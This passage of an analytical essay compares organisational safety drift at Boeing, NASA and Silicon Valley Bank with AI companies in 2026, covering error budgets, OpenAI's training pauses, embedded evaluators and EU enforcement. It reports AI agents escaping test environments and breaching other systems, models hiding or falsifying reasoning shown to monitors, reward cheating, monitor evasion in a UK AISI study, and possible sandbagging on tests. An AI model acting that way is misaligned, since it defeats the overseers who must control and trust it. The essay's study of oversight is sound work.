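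Kroll and colleagues add that when Boeing defended the software that pushed the nose down, it cited the software's good record in a military tanker, the KC-46. The version in the 737 MAX differed in important ways, which Boeing did not tell pilots about.

Rasmussen's reason for involving line staff is that they know the system well. Boeing's representatives knew the aircraft well, but they also worked for a company that was in a hurry. Barkett and colleagues conclude that safety staff should report through a separate structure that release dates do not affect. These staff should be able to stop a release, and managers who want to ship it should not be able to overrule them. Every safety objection should also get a written reply. The Uber crash supports the same conclusion, since the company had no separate safety department.

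Rasmussen's position is easier to defend if one person manages the hazard and someone else checks the work, as he wanted for critical functions. On this reading, a line manager at Boeing should have been responsible for making the software safe, and the FAA should have verified it with its own staff.

Someone must still decide what happens when the manager wants to proceed and the checker objects. Rasmussen treated safety as one of several criteria in an ordinary business decision, while Barkett and colleagues would let the checker overrule the manager. For rare catastrophes, they have the better argument, because a manager who takes the risk will probably have changed jobs before the accident. Their approach would cause more unnecessary delays, however, since a checker with no production target loses little by saying no.

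A separate employer does not guarantee independence either. Congressional investigators found that FAA managers had overruled agency engineers who raised concerns about the certification. Kroll and colleagues similarly argue that official critics inside a company need information, protection from retaliation and real influence over the decision. In experiments, appointing a devil's advocate has had little effect on a team when the other members knew the dissent was a formality.

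### Deciding before the pressure arrives

A company can also commit itself in advance. Kroll and colleagues take an example from site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running. Practitioners give each service an "error budget". If a service may be unavailable for 0.1% of the time, its budget is about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Developers can launch new features while some of the budget remains. Once outages have used it up, launches stop until the service is reliable again. Senior managers can usually override the rule, but they must explain the decision in a review afterwards.

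The managers agree to the budget before anyone has a product waiting, so an engineer who asks for a delay does not have to win the same argument each time. Silicon Valley Bank had no such commitment. When an internal stress test showed that its bonds would lose value if interest rates rose, the risk department changed the assumptions in its model. Rates did rise, and losses on the bonds set off the run that destroyed the bank about two and a half years after the test.

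An AI developer could attach a similar rule to the monthly test in which its monitor has to find 200 planted records of misbehaviour. It could agree that if the monitor flags fewer than 180, no new training run starts until engineers find out why. The budget would have to count failed protections rather than catastrophes, because no number of catastrophes is acceptable.

Error budgets suit online services because outages also drive away customers. Kroll and colleagues doubt that a company will bind itself when safety conflicts with both its short-term and long-term interests. They think the commitment must then come from outside the company, for instance through regulation.

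### Are AI companies drifting?

Barkett and colleagues make the fullest case that AI companies are under pressure toward the boundary. They studied the *Challenger* disaster, the 737 MAX crashes and the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. At Three Mile Island, operators had got used to handling minor faults with improvised workarounds that they did not report systematically. Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms in these cases and argue that all four are now at work in AI companies. The table separates their observations from their inferences.

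| Mechanism | In earlier accidents | What is known about AI companies | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Boeing chose the faster and cheaper design | They compete with each other, and the United States competes with China | Competition has made them weaken protections |
| False assurance from past success | NASA took safe returns as proof of safety | They use test results and uneventful releases as evidence | They would otherwise have asked for more evidence |
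| Structural secrecy, where the division of work stops information from spreading | Reports of workarounds at Three Mile Island did not reach people who could act | Safety researchers have left, saying that products came first | Warnings did not reach or influence those who decide |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing staff did much of the FAA's work | They write their own safety thresholds and judge whether a model has reached them | Oversight used to be stronger |

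The known facts do not show that any company dropped a protection to save time or money. Barkett and colleagues admit that "consistency is not proof" and that the same facts would fit companies learning under difficult conditions. They also concede that AI companies discuss their own risks much more openly than NASA or Boeing did.

The comparison is weakest for the erosion of oversight. Barkett and colleagues call it perhaps the most advanced of the four mechanisms, but they also describe the governance of AI as embryonic, which means there was little oversight to erode. AI companies assess themselves much as Boeing did, but the FAA started with the power to check aircraft and delegated much of the work. Governments started with almost no power over AI models and have been gaining it.

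Kroll and colleagues describe similar conditions, including rushed releases, safety reviews without a veto, and managers who treat research on harms as a threat to the company's reputation. They also rely mostly on comparisons with past disasters. Their more direct evidence includes a study in which people working on responsible AI reported that their organisations' structures and incentives hindered their work. They also cite testimony from Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, that the company ignored its own researchers' findings about Instagram's effects on teenage girls. These accounts come from insiders, but they do not show whether conditions have got worse.

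The word "drift" can also mislead because, at an AI company, the boundary may be moving toward the people, whereas in Rasmussen's diagram people move toward a boundary that mostly stays where it is. Suppose better safeguards add 0.3 units to the margin each week, while more capable models remove 0.8. The margin then shrinks by 0.5 units a week, as in the toy example, even if everybody follows every rule. A campaign against shortcuts would not help in this case, since nobody is taking any. The company would have to improve its safeguards faster or its models more slowly. Competition still matters because it affects how fast companies train new models.

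### The record of 2026

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, gives the most direct account of pressure inside the companies. She spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They told her that many employees no longer believe their companies' most powerful unreleased models can be safely released, and that some think training should stop. Employees also said they feared that executives would put profit before safety. Anthropic had gone public a few days earlier, so its managers now answer to stock market investors as well.

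These sources are anonymous, and the article does not establish how many employees share their views. Their doubts also fit poorly with the theory of normalization, because the people who approved the *Challenger* launch sincerely thought it was safe, whereas many AI staff apparently do not think their strongest models are safe. If danger has come to seem normal at these companies, it does not seem normal to everyone there. Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, which fits structural secrecy better.

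Over the same year, AI agents at leading companies got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems.

OpenAI slowed its own work twice. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the company's caution to the Hugging Face breach and to early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was pausing frontier training efforts and moving resources to safety. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (Axios, August 2026) reported that the pause was to last two weeks and covered some of the reinforcement learning.

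The second pause, which followed the September escape, ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered the training and evaluation of the most capable models. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Stopping the escaped model's job took two and a half hours, though some of that time may have passed before anyone gave the order.

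Both pauses look like learning by Barkett and colleagues' test, because each followed new information about safety. The release of Astra is harder to interpret, because the model was on the market by 11 September, less than a month after OpenAI had named it as a reason for caution. The safeguards may have been ready by then, or the company may have been unwilling to wait. Demand was strong. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that use of Astra strained the company's computers so much that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

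In the toy example, a pause achieves little by itself. The two pauses total about three and a half weeks, so a company that would have reached the boundary in week 80 reaches it in week 84. The table shows how much depends on what people do during and after a pause.

| What happens | Week in which the company reaches the boundary |
|---|---|
| No pause | 80 |
| Pause, then the same drift as before | 84 |
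| Pause in which engineers add 10 units of margin, then the same drift | 104 |
| Pause, then 20% faster drift as staff catch up | 70 |

The new limits on internet access therefore matter more than the lost weeks of training, as long as the company keeps the limits in place when it is busy.

A company also loses more by pausing alone than by pausing with its rivals, because rivals that keep working may win some of its customers. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of a coordinated voluntary pause at a staff meeting in September, though agreement with competitors might be difficult. Each company would have a reason to continue in secret, so they would also need a way to check on each other. Altman later praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for limits on AI development across the industry.

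### Which measures change the pressure?

Much of the new oversight in 2026 consists of observation. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access much like that of employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI described its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

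Anthropic compared its arrangement to the examiners who work inside banks, but a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change, while METR can only report what it finds. Barkett and colleagues recommend evaluators whose access does not depend on the company's cooperation, which these arrangements do not provide. Still, a critical report that a company cannot veto could cost it money, because the report may worry customers, investors and staff. Kroll and colleagues note that leading AI experts can easily change employers and do leave companies that they think are not serious about safety.

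The European Union has more direct powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A fine's effect on a decision depends on how likely the fine is. Suppose a company has a turnover of €50 billion, and delaying a model for more safety work would cost it €500 million in profit. The maximum fine is €1.5 billion. If the company cares only about money, the fine makes the delay worthwhile only if the chance of paying it is above one in three. A ban on sales in Europe might cost much more.

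The Commission has not yet shown how readily it will use these powers. In early December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research and so does not cover the tests from which the agents escaped. If they are right, the strongest outside pressure would not apply at the stage when some of the most serious incidents have happened.

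| Measure | Effect on the pressure | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| METR staff at Anthropic, assessors at OpenAI | Observe it, and may change it through publicity | The companies grant the access |
| Pauses at OpenAI | Stop the movement for a time | The pressure is still there afterwards |
| Training without internet access | Adds a protection | Managers may relax it later |
| Safety documentation before each training run, as OpenAI proposes | Changes it if somebody can refuse permission | OpenAI is still working out its guidelines |
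| EU fines and sales restrictions | Change it | Nobody knows how likely they are |
| Limits across the industry | Would change it for every company at once | The companies have not agreed on any |

### Is the danger in the company or in the model?

All of these measures assume that a well-run company can keep a powerful model under control. Kroll and colleagues reject the idea of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself. They want researchers to study how harm arises when people, organisations and software interact in a real setting. They think talk of hypothetical future inventions distracts from this.

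Their best argument is that safety is not a property of a model, since the same model can be harmless on an isolated computer and dangerous with access to a hospital's records. They describe an American system that chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Less was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the system underestimated how ill the Black patients were. The developers had been concerned about bias, but they had chosen the wrong thing to predict, and predicting costs more accurately would not have helped. Similarly, a company can improve its test scores for years while its managers release models that fail the tests. The July breach fits this account, since the models escaped through a service that OpenAI had connected to their test environment.

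The opposing view is that a sufficiently capable model is a hazard however well its maker is run. One researcher told Mills that if companies keep making models smarter, the models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and that many existing safeguards will then stop working. Mills's interviewees gave two reasons to expect this: training by trial and error rewards a model for a high score even if it cheats to get one, and the most advanced models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

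Rasmussen's own theory gives this view some support. He wrote that no control system performs better than its measuring channel. A company can make a boiler safer by reading its pressure gauge more often and acting on the readings, because a boiler can't falsify them. If a model can falsify the evidence its overseers rely on, then better managers, independent checkers and protected budgets all depend on evidence that may be false. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

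The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Kroll and colleagues favour designs that remove a hazard over controls that contain it. For a model that nobody can reliably oversee, this could mean not training it, which is what some of the worried employees want. The organisation that decides whether to train is also under pressure. Real models escaped in 2026, so the complaint about hypothetical inventions is now much weaker.

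They still disagree about where to focus effort, and an experiment could help settle that. Researchers could instruct models of different ability to get past a company's controls, and test each model against both ordinary controls and the best available ones. The invented figures below are the share of attempts that succeed.

| Controls | Weaker model | Stronger model, if organisation matters more | Stronger model, if capability matters more |
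|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Best available | 1% | 1% | 25% |

Kroll and colleagues would be right to concentrate on the organisation if good controls kept working as models improved. But if the success rate rose even under the best controls, good management would not be enough, and somebody would have to limit the models.

The UK AI Security Institute's report on monitoring contains some early evidence of this kind. When researchers told models to escape from deliberately weak simulated test environments, recent models more often evaded a monitor that had access to their actions but not their reasoning. This supports the view that capability matters, but the result corresponds to the top row of the table because the environments were weak and the monitor's access was limited.

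In a full experiment, a high success rate under the best controls would be clear evidence of danger, but a low rate would be weaker evidence of safety because the model might have detected the test and held back.
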